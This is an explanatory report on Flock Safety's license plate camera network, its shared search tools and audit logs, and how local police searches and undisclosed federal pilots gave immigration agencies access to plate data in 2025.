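# Cities Drop Flock Safety Cameras After Immigration Agencies Access Plate Data

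## How Flock's cameras and shared search network work

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, leases automated license plate readers (ALPRs) to police departments, businesses and neighborhood associations across the United States. These cameras photograph passing vehicles, and their software reads the plates and stores each sighting with its time and place. Flock lets its police customers search one another's cameras, so an officer in one town can look for a car in thousands of others. In May 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* revealed that local officers were running such searches for federal immigration agents. Cities then began to end their contracts. DeFlock, a grassroots group that campaigns against the technology, counted more than 50 agencies and local governments that canceled, suspended or rejected a contract, or switched off their cameras,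 between January and mid-August 2026 (Rankin and Lauer, 2026, *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*).

### The company and its customers

Chief executive Garrett Langley co-founded Flock in 2017. Researchers at the University of Washington Center for Human Rights obtained Flock records from dozens of police agencies in Washington state. Their 2025 report, *Leaving the Door Wide Open*, links Flock's rapid growth to its low-cost, solar-powered cameras, which connect wirelessly to a national network.

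Figures for Flock's size vary with the date and with what people count. 404 Media reported in May 2025 that Flock had cameras in more than 5,000 communities. In October 2025 the Washington researchers repeated the company's figure of more than 80,000 cameras in 49 states. A month later, in a letter to the Federal Trade Commission, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi put Flock's reported customers at over 5,000 police departments, 1,000 businesses and numerous homeowners associations (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2025). In July 2026 Flock counted more than 6,000 communities. By August 2026 it claimed more than 120,000 cameras, according to Watford (2026) of the news service Stateline.

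Flock's customers include police, sheriffs, school districts and public housing authorities. *Flock LPR*, Flock Safety's product page, also lists apartment complexes and houses of worship as users. Private customers can share their camera data with the police automatically, as Home Depot, Lowe's and the mall owner Simon do. Flock says the police share nothing back, so a store cannot search police cameras. The police in Yakima, Washington, had access to the cameras of 92 Lowe's stores, some in other states.

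### From passing car to alert

A Flock camera photographs every vehicle that passes, whether or not the police have any interest in the driver. Software then turns the picture into text. Langley (2026) explains in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* that basic optical character recognition reports whatever characters it detects. Flock instead uses machine learning models, which it trains on plate designs from all 50 states and retrains every week as the designs change. Each reading has a confidence score.

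The software also records the car's make and color, and details such as bumper stickers, a roof rack or a broken window. Flock has marketed this description as a "vehicle fingerprint" and now sells it as Vehicle Signature. It lets police search for a car without knowing its plate number. The Texas Tribune (2026) gives the example of an officer looking for a blue Toyota Corolla with bumper stickers.

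Flock stores the image and text in its central database for a retention period that the customer chooses. The default was 30 days until August 2026, when Langley cut it to seven. Existing customers keep the period they already had. The retention period does not apply to copies in search results, which each agency can keep for as long as it chooses.

The system also compares the plate with hotlists, lists of wanted plates. One comes from the National Crime Information Center, the FBI's database of stolen vehicles, wanted people and other police records. Customers can add their own. In a January 2024 contract, Flock Safety (2024) offered the police of Shrewsbury, Missouri, unlimited custom hotlists. After press coverage of a wrongful traffic stop, Langley said the system matches both the plate number and the issuing state and filters out low-confidence readings before it alerts officers. He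 said officers are then supposed to confirm the plate by eye before they stop anyone.

Most cars do not match any hotlist, but police can still search the records of those cars for as long as the database holds them. The immigration dispute has mainly concerned these searches.

Flock's AI search tool, FreeForm, lets an officer type a description in ordinary language and returns images that match. The company introduced it in *The Future of Investigations* as an extension of the vehicle fingerprint, and advertises it as working without facial recognition. Officers have nonetheless used it to find people. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* describes a search for a person in an orange vest and construction hat, and others that mentioned a target's race or signs of political affiliation. Some of these searches covered many hundreds of cameras at once. According to a lawsuit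 cited by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, other Flock tools can use stored sightings to flag repeat visitors to an area or list vehicles that often appear near one another.

### Who owns the cameras and the data

Cities pay Flock for a service rather than buying the cameras. Under Flock Safety's *Terms and Conditions* (July 22, 2025 version), the hardware remains the company's exclusive property, and the customer may not remove, move or alter it.

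Customers own the data, but Flock receives a license to use it to run the service and a perpetual right to strip out identifying details and use the rest for purposes that include training machine learning systems. The July 2025 terms also allowed Flock itself to disclose footage to law enforcement or other third parties if the law required it, or if the company believed in good faith that disclosure was reasonably necessary to comply with legal process or to deal with an emergency, fraud or a security problem.

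Flock has rewritten these terms several times since. Stanley (2026), an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), found that the version of February 16, 2026 no longer contained a flat promise not to sell customer data. That version also gave Flock the exclusive right to control how and when customers get access to the data. Flock said at the time that customers still owned and controlled their data and that the new wording only simplified the old. In August 2026 the company added to the contract an explicit promise never to sell the data. Haley (2026), Flock's chief legal officer, announced that change in *Building on Trust*, along with the removal of a clause that had let Flock disclose confidential customer information when a government agency cited a risk of imminent harm. The new terms apply only to customers whose agreements refer to the terms on Flock's website, so a city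 that signed a fixed, standalone contract keeps the wording it signed.

### Who can search whose cameras

Flock calls each customer's cameras and software a network, and an administrator at the police department decides who else may search it. The administrator can keep the network closed to outsiders, share it one-to-one with a named agency, or open it to every agency in the state or within a set distance, such as ten miles.

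National Lookup, the widest setting, lets an agency search the cameras of every agency nationwide that has also turned it on. An administrator turns it on by ticking a single box, and officers need no warrant to use it. In Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), Langley described it as a tool for investigating far-reaching crimes such as human trafficking and for finding missing persons, and said it accepts only complete plate numbers.

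A department that wants to search nationally must open its own cameras to every other member. Flock told Congress in August 2025 that about 75 percent of its law enforcement customers had opted in, and Wyden and Krishnamoorthi thought this requirement was the likely reason. Their explanation is plausible, because a police chief who wants to follow a stolen car across a state line has an obvious use for the tool, while it is much harder to see from the settings page that distant agencies can search the town's cameras for their own purposes.

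In Renton, Washington, the police department's sharing report listed 91 organizations that had opened their networks to it, but the log of its own searches included some that reached as many as 6,511 networks. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights also found thousands of searches of local cameras by agencies that appeared on no list of approved partners. National Lookup may explain the difference, but the researchers could not tell from the records which departments had turned it on, and they doubted that administrators always understood what they had enabled.

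Flock turned off National Lookup for California agencies in March 2025, according to its notice to customers there (Flock Safety, 2026). 404 Media's *Flock Removes States From National Lookup Tool After ICE and Abortion Searches* reports that the company also stopped agencies elsewhere from searching cameras in Illinois and Virginia. In August 2025, Flock announced in *Ensuring Local Compliance* (Flock Safety, 2025) that it would put federal agencies in a separate user category and exclude them from statewide and national searches. Federal agencies now need one-to-one permission, but local police who search on their behalf do not.

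### One search and the trail it leaves

Flock requires officers to enter a reason before they can run a search. On March 6, 2025, someone at the Dallas Police Department entered "ICE+ERO", the initials of Immigration and Customs Enforcement and its deportation branch. The department ran several searches with that reason, covering 6,674 networks with 77,771 devices, 404 Media reported. Dallas police declined to comment on the searches.

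Flock keeps a network audit for each agency, which logs every search that included that agency's cameras. The Dallas searches included cameras used by police in Danville, Illinois, so they appeared in Danville's audit. Reporters at 404 Media learned of the searches after researchers obtained that audit through a public records request and shared it with them.

The logs' total of 6,674 networks is higher than the opt-in rate would suggest. Three-quarters of 5,000 police departments is only 3,750. Sheriffs, other public bodies and private customers may make up the rest, but the logs do not identify the networks.

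Officers choose the area and time period a search covers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained the logs of two searches from Johnson County, Texas, in May 2025. The reason logged for both was "had an abortion, search for female." The first search covered one week of data from 17,684 cameras in 1,295 networks. The second covered a month of data from 83,345 cameras in 6,809 networks, including those of the police in Prosser, Washington. The sheriff and Flock have described this as a search for a missing woman whose family feared for her safety. EFF's documents show that deputies were also collecting evidence about the abortion as part of a death investigation.

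Until late 2025 a line in the network audit held the following:

- the officer who searched, and the officer's agency
- the date of the search and the period it covered
- the number of networks and devices searched
- the full or partial plate, and any filters such as vehicle make
- the stated reason and, where the officer gave one, a case number

A companion log, the organization audit, has the same fields but covers searches by an agency's own staff. Neither log records what a search found. Some departments also publish a few figures on a web page that Flock calls a transparency portal. Langley counted more than 1,500 such pages in August 2026.

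Every agency whose cameras are included in a search gets a record of it, so one town's audit can reveal police work across the country. A log obtained by 404 Media held more than 700,000 searches from June 2025 alone. The log is still only a partial record. *Texas Police Are Running Constitutionally Questionable AI License Plate Searches for ICE*, published by The Barbed Wire, notes that Danville's audit omits any search that did not include Danville's cameras.

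The reason field is a weaker source than the rest of the log because it contains whatever the officer chose to type. RANGE Media's *'Alien.' 'Ice pick-up.' 'immigration violation.'* (2025) examined the Spokane County, Washington, sheriff's network audit for roughly the first half of 2025. Almost 70,000 searches had "investigation" as the only reason and no case number. In 20 searches, county and city officers entered only "1". The sheriff's 2024 training slides listed "investigation" as an example of a bad reason. An entry such as "ICE" is good evidence that an officer linked the search to that agency, but a vague entry does not rule out a connection to immigration. Keyword counts of immigration searches will therefore miss any that officers labeled in general terms.

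In December 2025 Flock reduced the information in the network audit after several police departments released logs without blacking out the plates and a website called HaveIBeenFlocked made more than 2.3 million plate numbers searchable. Flock Safety (2025) told police by email on December 9 that, to protect officers and active investigations, the audit would no longer include officer names, plates, vehicle fingerprints or the free-text reason. A new required category, the offense type, would describe the purpose of each search. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* noted that the change withheld these details from police departments as well as the public.

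Immigration searches remained visible under the new categories. In January 2026, officers of Florida's wildlife agency ran searches under headings such as "Immigration (civil/administrative) - I.C.E.", each across more than 5,000 networks, according to 404 Media's *Florida's Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE*. Standard headings are easier to count than free text, but a city can no longer tell from its audit log which officer ran a search or which car the officer was looking for.

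### The federal agencies named in the logs

The immigration agencies in these records all belong to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) controls the borders, and its uniformed force, the Border Patrol, polices the stretches between official crossings. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) works mostly inside the country and has two main branches. Enforcement and Removal Operations (ERO) detains and deports people. Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) is a criminal investigation branch that has worked on terrorism, child exploitation and the smuggling of drugs and people, but it has also taken part in workplace immigration raids.

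A search for HSI may therefore have nothing to do with deportation. Flock cites a 2024 case in which police in Taylor, Michigan, worked with HSI against a child sex trafficking ring and arrested seven people with the help of Flock's cameras. The Barbed Wire reviewed the searches by Texas agencies in Danville's audit and found that nearly 70 percent of the 91 from 2024 were for HSI. It concluded that these probably did not concern immigration enforcement.

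The same label became harder to interpret in 2025, when the Trump administration moved much of HSI to deportation work. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights cites reports that the move involved about 90 percent of the investigations division's staff. In Spokane County, an HSI account searched the sheriff's cameras 182 times in the first half of that year. Some searches were logged with human trafficking or a case number as the reason, but many were logged only as "investigative" or "officer safety."

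Whether a case is criminal or civil can determine what police may legally share. Washington state, for instance, bars its police from giving immigration authorities nonpublic personal information in noncriminal matters. Spokane County's sheriff, John Nowels, told RANGE Media that deputies would look up plates for HSI in a human trafficking case but not for civil immigration detainers, requests to hold a person for deportation.

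In the Washington audits, Border Patrol agents gave "narcotics trafficking" and "money laundering" as reasons for some searches, "immigration" for others, and sometimes only "targeting."

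## Local police searches made for immigration agencies, found in May 2025

ICE had no contract with Flock in May 2025, but local police were looking up cars for its agents. 404 Media reported the searches on May 27, citing a network audit from the police in Danville, a small city in Illinois. The researchers who had requested the audit asked to stay anonymous because they feared retaliation.

Anyone can make such a request. *FOIA Request* (2025), on the records-request website MuckRock, reproduces one that a user sent to the Danville police on February 9, 2025. The user asked for the department's two Flock audits from June 1, 2024 onward, and the police sent spreadsheets. 404 Media's data run to May 5, 2025, so they may come from a different request.

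### One city's log of searches from across the country

The Danville audit listed millions of searches, and the researchers found more than 4,000 with an immigration term in the reason field. Officers had typed reasons including "immigration", "ICE", "ICE+ERO", "illegal immigration" and "ICE WARRANT". Some searches that mentioned ICE were made during the Biden administration, but all those that gave "immigration" as the reason came after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025.

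The audit recorded every search that covered Danville's cameras, wherever the officer was, so the researchers did not need records from the agencies that made the searches. 404 Media found entries from police and sheriffs in Florida, Arkansas, Louisiana, South Carolina, Virginia, Arizona and Texas, and from the Missouri State Highway Patrol.

404 Media and the University of Washington Center for Human Rights call this "side-door access". A local officer with a Flock account runs the search for a federal agent who has no access. Flock acknowledged in August 2025 that it had also run limited pilots with CBP and HSI, according to *Reported*, the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's timeline of the disclosures.

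A Florida state trooper described handling these requests in the Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* (2026). ICE agents phone the trooper about someone they want to arrest. If they show a warrant for the person's arrest or deportation, the trooper checks where and when the person's car usually appears so the agents can plan where to stop it.

Some local officers also have immigration powers under a program called 287(g), through which ICE delegates part of its authority to state and local police. Trump ordered DHS to expand the program in January 2025, and Florida enrolled nearly 800 officers from its wildlife agency that August. 404 Media found 38 entries from the agency's January 2026 immigration searches in the log of Ball State University in Indiana. Jay Stanley of the ACLU told the outlet that the program's growth made the question of direct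 federal access "almost moot".

### What the police said

Danville's police chief, Chris Yates, said the data did not show his department searching for ICE. The mayor, Rickey Williams Jr., said that "what is being alleged is not happening." Neither man addressed the main finding, that other agencies had searched Danville's cameras. Yates did not reply when 404 Media asked about those searches.

Several departments that had run searches said they were investigating ordinary crimes. The deputy chief in Glencoe, Illinois, said HSI had made an informal request about a criminal matter. Police in Evanston, Illinois, said they had helped Homeland Security find a member of a nationwide retail theft ring. The Missouri State Highway Patrol had entered "immigration" as a reason for a search, but said it followed a traffic stop with signs of human trafficking.

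*Milwaukee PD accessed Illinois Flock cameras for classified investigation* (Holmes, 2025) reports three searches made in 2024 by an intelligence unit of the Milwaukee police, with reasons such as "HSI vehicle loader". A police spokesperson similarly said the searches were part of a classified criminal case, connected to a federal drug task force, that had nothing to do with immigration.

Outsiders cannot check most of these explanations, but they are plausible for HSI, which investigates many kinds of crime. The 4,000 searches therefore all had a stated link to immigration or an immigration agency, but some had nothing to do with deportation. Searches marked "ICE+ERO" are harder to explain this way because deportation is ERO's job.

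The log attributed one search for an "immigration violation" to an officer from Palos Heights, Illinois, who worked with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The police chief, Mike Yott, told 404 Media that he did not know what the search was for and suggested that the wording might be poor. Later records showed that a DEA agent had used the officer's password without the officer's knowledge, according to 404 Media's *Feds Used Local Cop's Password to Do Immigration Surveillance With Flock Cameras*. The news outlet Unraveled had first reported the details.

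A detective in Louisville, Kentucky, had shared his Flock login with a DEA agent for drug cases, and the agent used it for searches with immigration terms in February and March 2025. The city's police said the detective had not known about those searches, WKMS (2025) reported. An audit identifies the account that ran a search, but someone other than its owner may have been using it.

### What the log cannot show

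The count of 4,000 may also be too low, because it leaves out vaguely labeled searches and searches that did not include Danville's cameras. But one investigation can produce several entries, so the number of searches does not equal the number of people police were looking for. The log also can't be used to determine how many arrests or deportations followed.

Hotlist alerts are another gap because they reach police without a search. In June 2026, EFF described an "Immigration Violator" list in the FBI's crime database that only ICE can add to. It includes plates linked to administrative warrants, which ICE agents issue without a judge. A police department that selects this list in Flock's settings gets an alert whenever one of its cameras detects a listed car. ICE gets no alert, but the department can pass on the sighting. EFF found that police in Sparks, Nevada, used the list even though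 their transparency portal listed immigration enforcement as a prohibited use.

### The Texas and California records

The Barbed Wire checked the Danville audit for searches by Texas agencies and found 307 with immigration-related terms. Of these, 91 came from the last seven months of 2024 and 216 from roughly the first four months of 2025, so the monthly rate about quadrupled. The stated reasons also changed. Most of the 2024 searches listed HSI, but in 2025 more than 83 percent listed a reason such as "immigration" or "ICE+ERO".

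Five agencies ran those 180 searches:

| Texas agency | Immigration searches in 2025, to May 5 |
|---|---|
| Houston Police Department | 109 |
| Texas Department of Public Safety | 50 |
| Dallas Police Department | 17 |
| Midland Police Department | 2 |
| Montgomery County Sheriff's Office | 2 |

Dallas police entered "ICE+ERO" as the reason for all 17 of their searches. When The Barbed Wire asked about them, the department cited a standing order under which it does not enforce immigration laws, but did not explain the entries. Houston police would not comment on their searches, and the other three agencies did not reply.

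In California, the campaign group Oakland Privacy obtained the Riverside County sheriff's network audit, which covered 491,000 searches between April 28 and May 30, 2025. Ten California agencies had searched on behalf of ICE, and the sheriffs of Orange and San Diego counties had also searched on behalf of CBP or the Border Patrol, according to The Markup's *California police are illegally sharing license plate data with ICE* (2025). The Markup counted more than 100 such searches and considered them violations of state law. California agencies could still search one another's cameras after the state was removed from National Lookup that March.

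Those 100 searches were a tiny share of the total. More than 64,000 others, about 13 percent, had only a vague reason such as "investigation" or "criminal justice". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy found these more disturbing than the searches that named a federal agency, because any of them could have been made for a federal agency. The Riverside sheriff's office gave "hsinvest" as the reason for four searches. It said they concerned narcotics and involved no federal agency, but conceded that some of its deputies' entries might not meet its policy.

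Later in June, 404 Media's *California Cops Investigate ‘Immigration Protest’ With AI-Camera System* reported that police in other states had repeatedly searched California cameras for ICE, and that they could do so because California agencies had chosen to share their data outside the state. One California department had also run a search about an "immigration protest".

The Virginia Center for Investigative Journalism found nearly 3,000 searches with terms such as "ICE" and "deportee" in 12 months of logs from two local Virginia agencies, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

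### The Johnson County search

Two days after the Danville story, Cox and Koebler's *A Texas Cop Searched License Plate Cameras Nationwide for a Woman* reported that an officer in Johnson County, Texas, had searched about 83,000 cameras for a woman who had had an abortion. The search was unrelated to immigration but used the same national network. It appeared in the audits of police in Yakima and Prosser, Washington, and Mount Prospect, Illinois. Abortion is legal in both states and almost entirely banned in Texas.

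Sheriff Adam King told the reporters that the woman's family "was worried that she was going to bleed to death" and that deputies wanted to get her to a hospital. The search found sightings of her car in Dallas, but King said Flock did not locate her. Deputies made contact with her two days later. Flock later said she had been a missing person and was never under criminal investigation.

The records of the death investigation, which EFF published in October 2025, contradict much of this account. According to the main record, the lead detective's affidavit, the investigation concerned a "non-viable fetus" and began when the woman's partner reported her abortion. She had taken the medication about two weeks earlier, so an emergency over bleeding seems unlikely, and the detective does not mention worried relatives.

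Deputies collected the partner's photographs, the envelope the medication came in and the instructions for taking it. They also asked the district attorney's office whether they could charge the woman, and learned that Texas law did not allow it. The Flock searches listed the case number of the death investigation.

A week later the woman came to the sheriff's office. Deputies questioned her about the abortion and read her text messages before learning that she had come to report an assault. She said her partner had choked her and held a gun to her head less than an hour after the abortion. Prosecutors later charged him in connection with the assault.

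The sergeant who ran the searches gave a different reason for them. He wrote that the partner's call did not make sense and that he feared the man had hurt the woman and her children. He found her car through a commercial database and entered its plate in Flock. He also mentioned a large amount of blood at the home, a detail missing from the detective's affidavit. The sergeant had not been to the home. He wrote his report on June 5, a week after the story came out.

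404 Media's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock* describes a report that another officer drafted with an AI tool from body camera audio. According to the report, deputies agreed that no criminal charge applied and considered whether a civil suit against the pill's supplier was possible. Flock responded that the authorities had said they could not charge the woman.

That is correct, and the sergeant may well have feared for her safety. But the records do not support the claim that her family asked for help. They also show that deputies were investigating the abortion and had considered charges, so Flock was wrong to say she was never under criminal investigation.

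### The House inquiry

On August 6, 2025, Representatives Robert Garcia of California and Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois opened an inquiry into Flock. Garcia was the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, and Krishnamoorthi held the same position on one of its subcommittees. In their letter to Langley, which Rep. Krishnamoorthi's office (2025) released, they cited both the immigration searches and the Johnson County case. They also reported a complaint from the Mount Prospect police that nobody had told them, before they joined National Lookup, that other members could search their data without a sharing agreement. The department has since left National Lookup.

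The letter asked for a briefing by September 8 and for the following by August 20:

- Flock's rules on who can use the data, and whether it requires a warrant
- a list of all National Lookup searches that mentioned abortion, ICE or CBP, with the date, the location and the agency responsible
- any contracts with ICE
- the details an officer must enter to run a search
- the uses Flock prohibits, how many requests it had blocked for that reason, and whether officers type a reason or choose it from a menu
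- the steps Flock had taken since June 1 to reduce the risks named in its own "Ethical Creed", including illegality and misuse, both in general and in National Lookup
- all its communications since June 1 with police agencies that used National Lookup

The list of searches would have shown far more than Danville's audit. Flock had told 404 Media that it keeps usage reports indefinitely, so the company should have been able to search the records of the whole network.

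Garcia and Krishnamoorthi could not force Flock to comply because Democrats were in the minority in the House. As the Long Beach Post noted of another of Garcia's inquiries, they could request information but not issue subpoenas. Democrats won the House in November 2026. *Rein in ICE* (America's Voice, 2026), a November 10 letter from immigrant advocacy groups to congressional leaders, addressed Garcia as the committee's incoming chair and called for subpoenas of senior immigration officials. As chair, Garcia will also be able to subpoena Flock.

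## Direct access for Border Patrol and Homeland Security Investigations in 2025

Two DHS agencies could also search Flock's camera data directly for part of 2025. Flock gave HSI a trial account from March 3 to May 1 and CBP one from May 9 to August 24, according to a timeline in Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026). The company did not announce either trial. In August, while CBP's trial was still running, it told a Denver television station that immigration agencies had no direct access to its network.

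These dates complicate 404 Media's May 27 report that ICE went through local police because it had no access of its own. HSI, a branch of ICE, had an account until less than four weeks before the report, and CBP had already received one.

### The Loveland records

On June 19, 2025, almost six weeks into the CBP trial, Langley responded to the first reports by stressing that each customer chooses its own sharing partners. "It is a local decision. Not my decision, and not Flock's decision," he wrote in a statement that the University of Washington Center for Human Rights quotes.

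The first public sign of direct access came in August, when 9NEWS's *Loveland Police sharing access to license plate reader data with Border Patrol* reported that police in Loveland, Colorado, were sharing their cameras with the Border Patrol. The Denver station had learned this from an open records request. A Flock spokesperson described a "1-to-1 sharing relationship" between the two agencies. Flock said that the Border Patrol was not a customer and was not on the national network, and that the company was still finding out how the arrangement had started.

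Denver had 111 Flock cameras and revoked Loveland's access to them, 9NEWS reported in *Denver cuts off Loveland’s access to Flock license plate-reading camera data*. Loveland police had also let the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) use their Flock account for searches related to ICE, according to Boulder Reporting Lab (2025).

On August 19, 9NEWS reported that Flock had given the Border Patrol its own account under an undisclosed pilot program. Agents could use the account to ask police departments for access to their cameras, and Loveland's department had agreed. The 74's *Local Police Aid ICE by Tapping School Cameras Amid Trump’s Immigration Crackdown* reported that at a school district near Houston, the campus police chief's administrative assistant granted the Border Patrol access in May.

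Six days later, 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide* used data from three police departments to show that CBP regularly searched more than 80,000 cameras, roughly the number Flock then claimed to have in the whole country. Flock's account had suggested that agents could see only the cameras of departments that had agreed to give them access, but a few one-to-one agreements could not have given CBP access to that many cameras.

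Flock's National Lookup tool probably gave federal agents access to data from cities that had no arrangement with them. Police in Syracuse, New York, said they had made no such arrangement and that federal agencies had reached the city's data through the tool. According to Central Current's *Federal immigration agents accessed Syracuse drivers data through secret Flock Safety deal*, once a single department in the national network accepted a request, agents could search every database shared on the network.

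In the Associated Press article *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns*, Tau and Burke (2025) give a much lower figure, finding that the Border Patrol had access through Flock to at least 1,600 plate readers in 22 states. They worked from police disclosures, which tend to list named partners and leave out National Lookup, so their figure is probably a partial count of the one-to-one agreements. The audits, by contrast, show how far a search actually went.

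### The Illinois audit and Langley's admission

Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias had championed a 2023 state law that bars sharing plate data for immigration enforcement. In June 2025, after the Johnson County abortion search, his office announced an audit of how a sample of 12 local police agencies shared their Flock data. In late August, the office independently discovered that CBP could search Illinois cameras. Giannoulias ordered Flock to shut off that access, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Finds License Plate Reader Company in Violation of State Law*.

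He announced on August 25 that the audit had found CBP had access to Illinois data, and he accused Flock of breaking the law, which the company disputed. He did not say how CBP had used that access, and the Associated Press noted that he did not claim the agency had been looking for immigrants. When the AP asked when CBP had searched the data, a spokesperson replied that the investigation was still going on.

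Some other federal users were already public. Adams (2025), in *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law*, checked the transparency portals of 14 Illinois agencies that list their sharing partners. The portals listed 551 organizations outside the state's own agencies, including the Postal Inspection Service, an Air Force base and the inspector general of the General Services Administration, which manages federal property.

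In September, Giannoulias's office found that police in Forest Park, a Chicago suburb, had also given CBP access to their plate data, through a system made by Motorola Solutions rather than Flock. Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data* reports that Motorola then helped the village shut off that access.

In a statement on August 25, Langley conceded that some of Flock Safety's public statements had "inadvertently provided inaccurate information". He wrote that the company had no contract with any DHS agency but had run "limited pilots" with CBP and HSI to help them fight human trafficking and fentanyl distribution. "We clearly communicated poorly," he added. He admitted that Flock had not built separate permissions for federal users to keep their access within local law. All federal pilots had stopped the week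 before. Langley promised to keep federal users out of statewide and national searches, which implies that some had been able to make them, contrary to what Flock had told 9NEWS.

Flock told the Associated Press that it was unaware of any immigration-related searches by the two agencies. This is hard to accept, because logs from Washington state show that Border Patrol users typed "immigration" as the reason for some of their searches. Langley wrote that Flock had reviewed the audit logs before he made his statement, and those logs included the reason field.

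It is unclear who at Flock approved the trials. Giannoulias's office said the company's leadership had been unaware of the CBP pilot, according to *State says Flock Safety broke the law* (2025). If so, the early denials may have been honest mistakes. But Flock had run other federal trials. Its timeline lists one for the FBI that began in 2021, one for the National Park Service in Tennessee from the same year, and two for ATF offices that ended in May and June 2025. The company says it usually runs such trials before a contract. Even if executives did not know about the CBP account, they had reason to ask about federal users before denying that any immigration agency had an account.

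Michael Soyfer, a lawyer who has challenged warrantless searches of Flock data in court, expected Flock's pause on federal access to achieve very little, according to the Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm Responds to Flock Safety Pausing Federal Access* (2025).

### What Flock told Senator Wyden

Wyden, who represents Oregon, had negotiated with Flock over the summer and announced in July that Flock would add privacy protections for drivers in his state. He came to think the company's search filters were easy to evade. In a letter to Langley on October 16, Wyden (2025) advised communities to remove the cameras.

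His staff had kept asking about federal access. In September, Flock officials told them that the Secret Service and the Naval Criminal Investigative Service (NCIS) had also received access that year. The officials also supplied search totals for CBP and HSI. The table lists these totals beside the dates that Flock later published.

| Agency | Trial dates in Flock's timeline | Searches reported to Wyden |
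|---|---|---|
| NCIS | January 2 to April 5, 2025 | No figure in the letter |
| HSI | March 3 to May 1, 2025 | About 175 |
| CBP | May 9 to August 24, 2025 | About 200 |
| Secret Service | Not listed | No figure in the letter |

Flock calls its timeline a full list of its federal pilots, but it omits the Secret Service without explanation. *ICE, Secret Service, Navy All Had Access to Flock's Nationwide Network* (Cox, 2025) reports that the Secret Service, when asked about the letter, would not discuss which systems it uses. NCIS confirmed that it had evaluated Flock and said it no longer had access.

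Flock also admitted to Wyden's office that, while the pilots were active, it had told customers it had no relationship with DHS. It blamed "internal miscommunication". Wyden called this deception and said the assurance that DHS had no access was one likely reason so many police departments had joined National Lookup.

Haley, Flock's chief legal officer, replied that the company was constantly improving its safeguards and that its openness with Wyden's staff was being used against it. He described credible allegations of abuse as statistically negligible across 6,000 communities, Hansen-White (2025) reported for the Oregon public radio station KLCC.

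### Whether Flock's totals fit the logs

Two hundred searches over the 108 days of the CBP trial average almost two a day, which fits the description of an agency that searched "regularly". A search of 80,000 cameras still counts as one search, so Flock could have a low count even though CBP reached most of the country.

Syracuse police provided some support for the HSI figure. A spokesman told Central Current that 175 "CBP-related searches" had included the city's data from March 10 to May 1. According to Flock's dates, CBP had no account until May 9. The number and end date match the HSI trial, so the police probably named the wrong agency. However, they had been in touch with Flock about the searches and may have taken the figure from the company.

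The CBP figure is harder to check. The Washington researchers found "thousands" of Border Patrol searches in local audits between May 9 and August 24. That is consistent with Flock's total only if they counted the same searches several times. They could easily have done so, because one national search adds a line to the audit of every agency it covers. Border Patrol searches appeared in the audits of 17 Washington agencies, so 200 searches could have produced up to 3,400 lines if every audit had covered the whole period. Several of the audits end in May or July, so the actual maximum is lower. The researchers do not say whether they removed duplicates.

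The HSI numbers therefore agree, and the CBP numbers may too. Counting the distinct Border Patrol searches in a single complete audit could show whether they do. Police in Renton, Chehalis and Centralia, for example, released audits that run from January into August 2025, but the University of Washington report does not give a total for each department.

### The University of Washington report

The report, published on October 21, 2025, remains the most detailed study of how federal agents gained access to data from one state's cameras. In July the researchers sent public records requests to 48 Washington police agencies that used Flock. They asked each for its network audit, its organization audit and its network sharing report, which lists the agencies it shares data with one-to-one. To compare agencies directly, they modeled the requests on earlier ones by Rose Terse, a researcher who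 had published the results on MuckRock. By October they had reviewed records from 35 jurisdictions.

They compared the sharing report with the network audit to distinguish the access a department had approved from the access agents had in practice. They call direct permission the "front door". They call access the "back door" when the audit showed Border Patrol searches but the sharing report showed no permission.

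| Type of access | Washington agencies |
|---|---|
| Front door: the agency had shared with the Border Patrol by name | Benton County Sheriff's Office; police in Arlington, Auburn, Lakewood, Richland, Sunnyside, Wenatchee and Yakima |
| Back door: the Border Patrol searched without the agency's explicit permission | Police in Black Diamond, Centralia, Chehalis, East Wenatchee, Eatonville, Ellensburg, Grandview, Mukilteo, Prosser and Renton |

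Dozens of Border Patrol users made the searches, and each search covered thousands of networks. Such searches appear in the audit of every front door agency that released one. Arlington refused to release its audit and Sunnyside did not disclose one, so the only evidence for those two cities is that they had given permission.

"Back door" may suggest a secret way around the settings, which Flock denies having built. The researchers left open the possibility that the ten departments had turned on National Lookup without realizing that this gave the Border Patrol access. Renton and Prosser had no federal or out-of-state partners on their sharing reports, yet the Border Patrol searched their cameras. Douglas County's sheriff did share with agencies in other states, but the Border Patrol does not appear in that office's audit. The list of named partners evidently did not determine who could search,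 which is consistent with access through National Lookup.

Yakima's records conflict with one another. A detailed sharing report shows that the city's police began sharing with the Border Patrol and HSI on May 19, 2025, at 6:03 p.m., but a simpler report with the same date lists neither agency. Yakima counts as a front door case, but the audits contain Border Patrol searches from both before and after May 19, when the recorded sharing began.

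Across the state, all but two of the agencies whose records allowed a comparison had searched more networks than their sharing reports listed. Organization audits do not name the networks, so even a department's own administrator cannot tell from them whose cameras a search covered.

The report found few "side door" searches by Washington officers. In the only case that listed ICE as the reason, a user at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran two searches on May 23, each covering roughly the previous day's data from 89 networks. Police in Kent and Richland also ran searches for HSI, and Renton police entered the name of an HSI agent. Tukwila and Puyallup officers searched for the Postal Inspection Service, which reportedly helped with immigration enforcement that year. None of these entries shows whether the case was criminal or civil.

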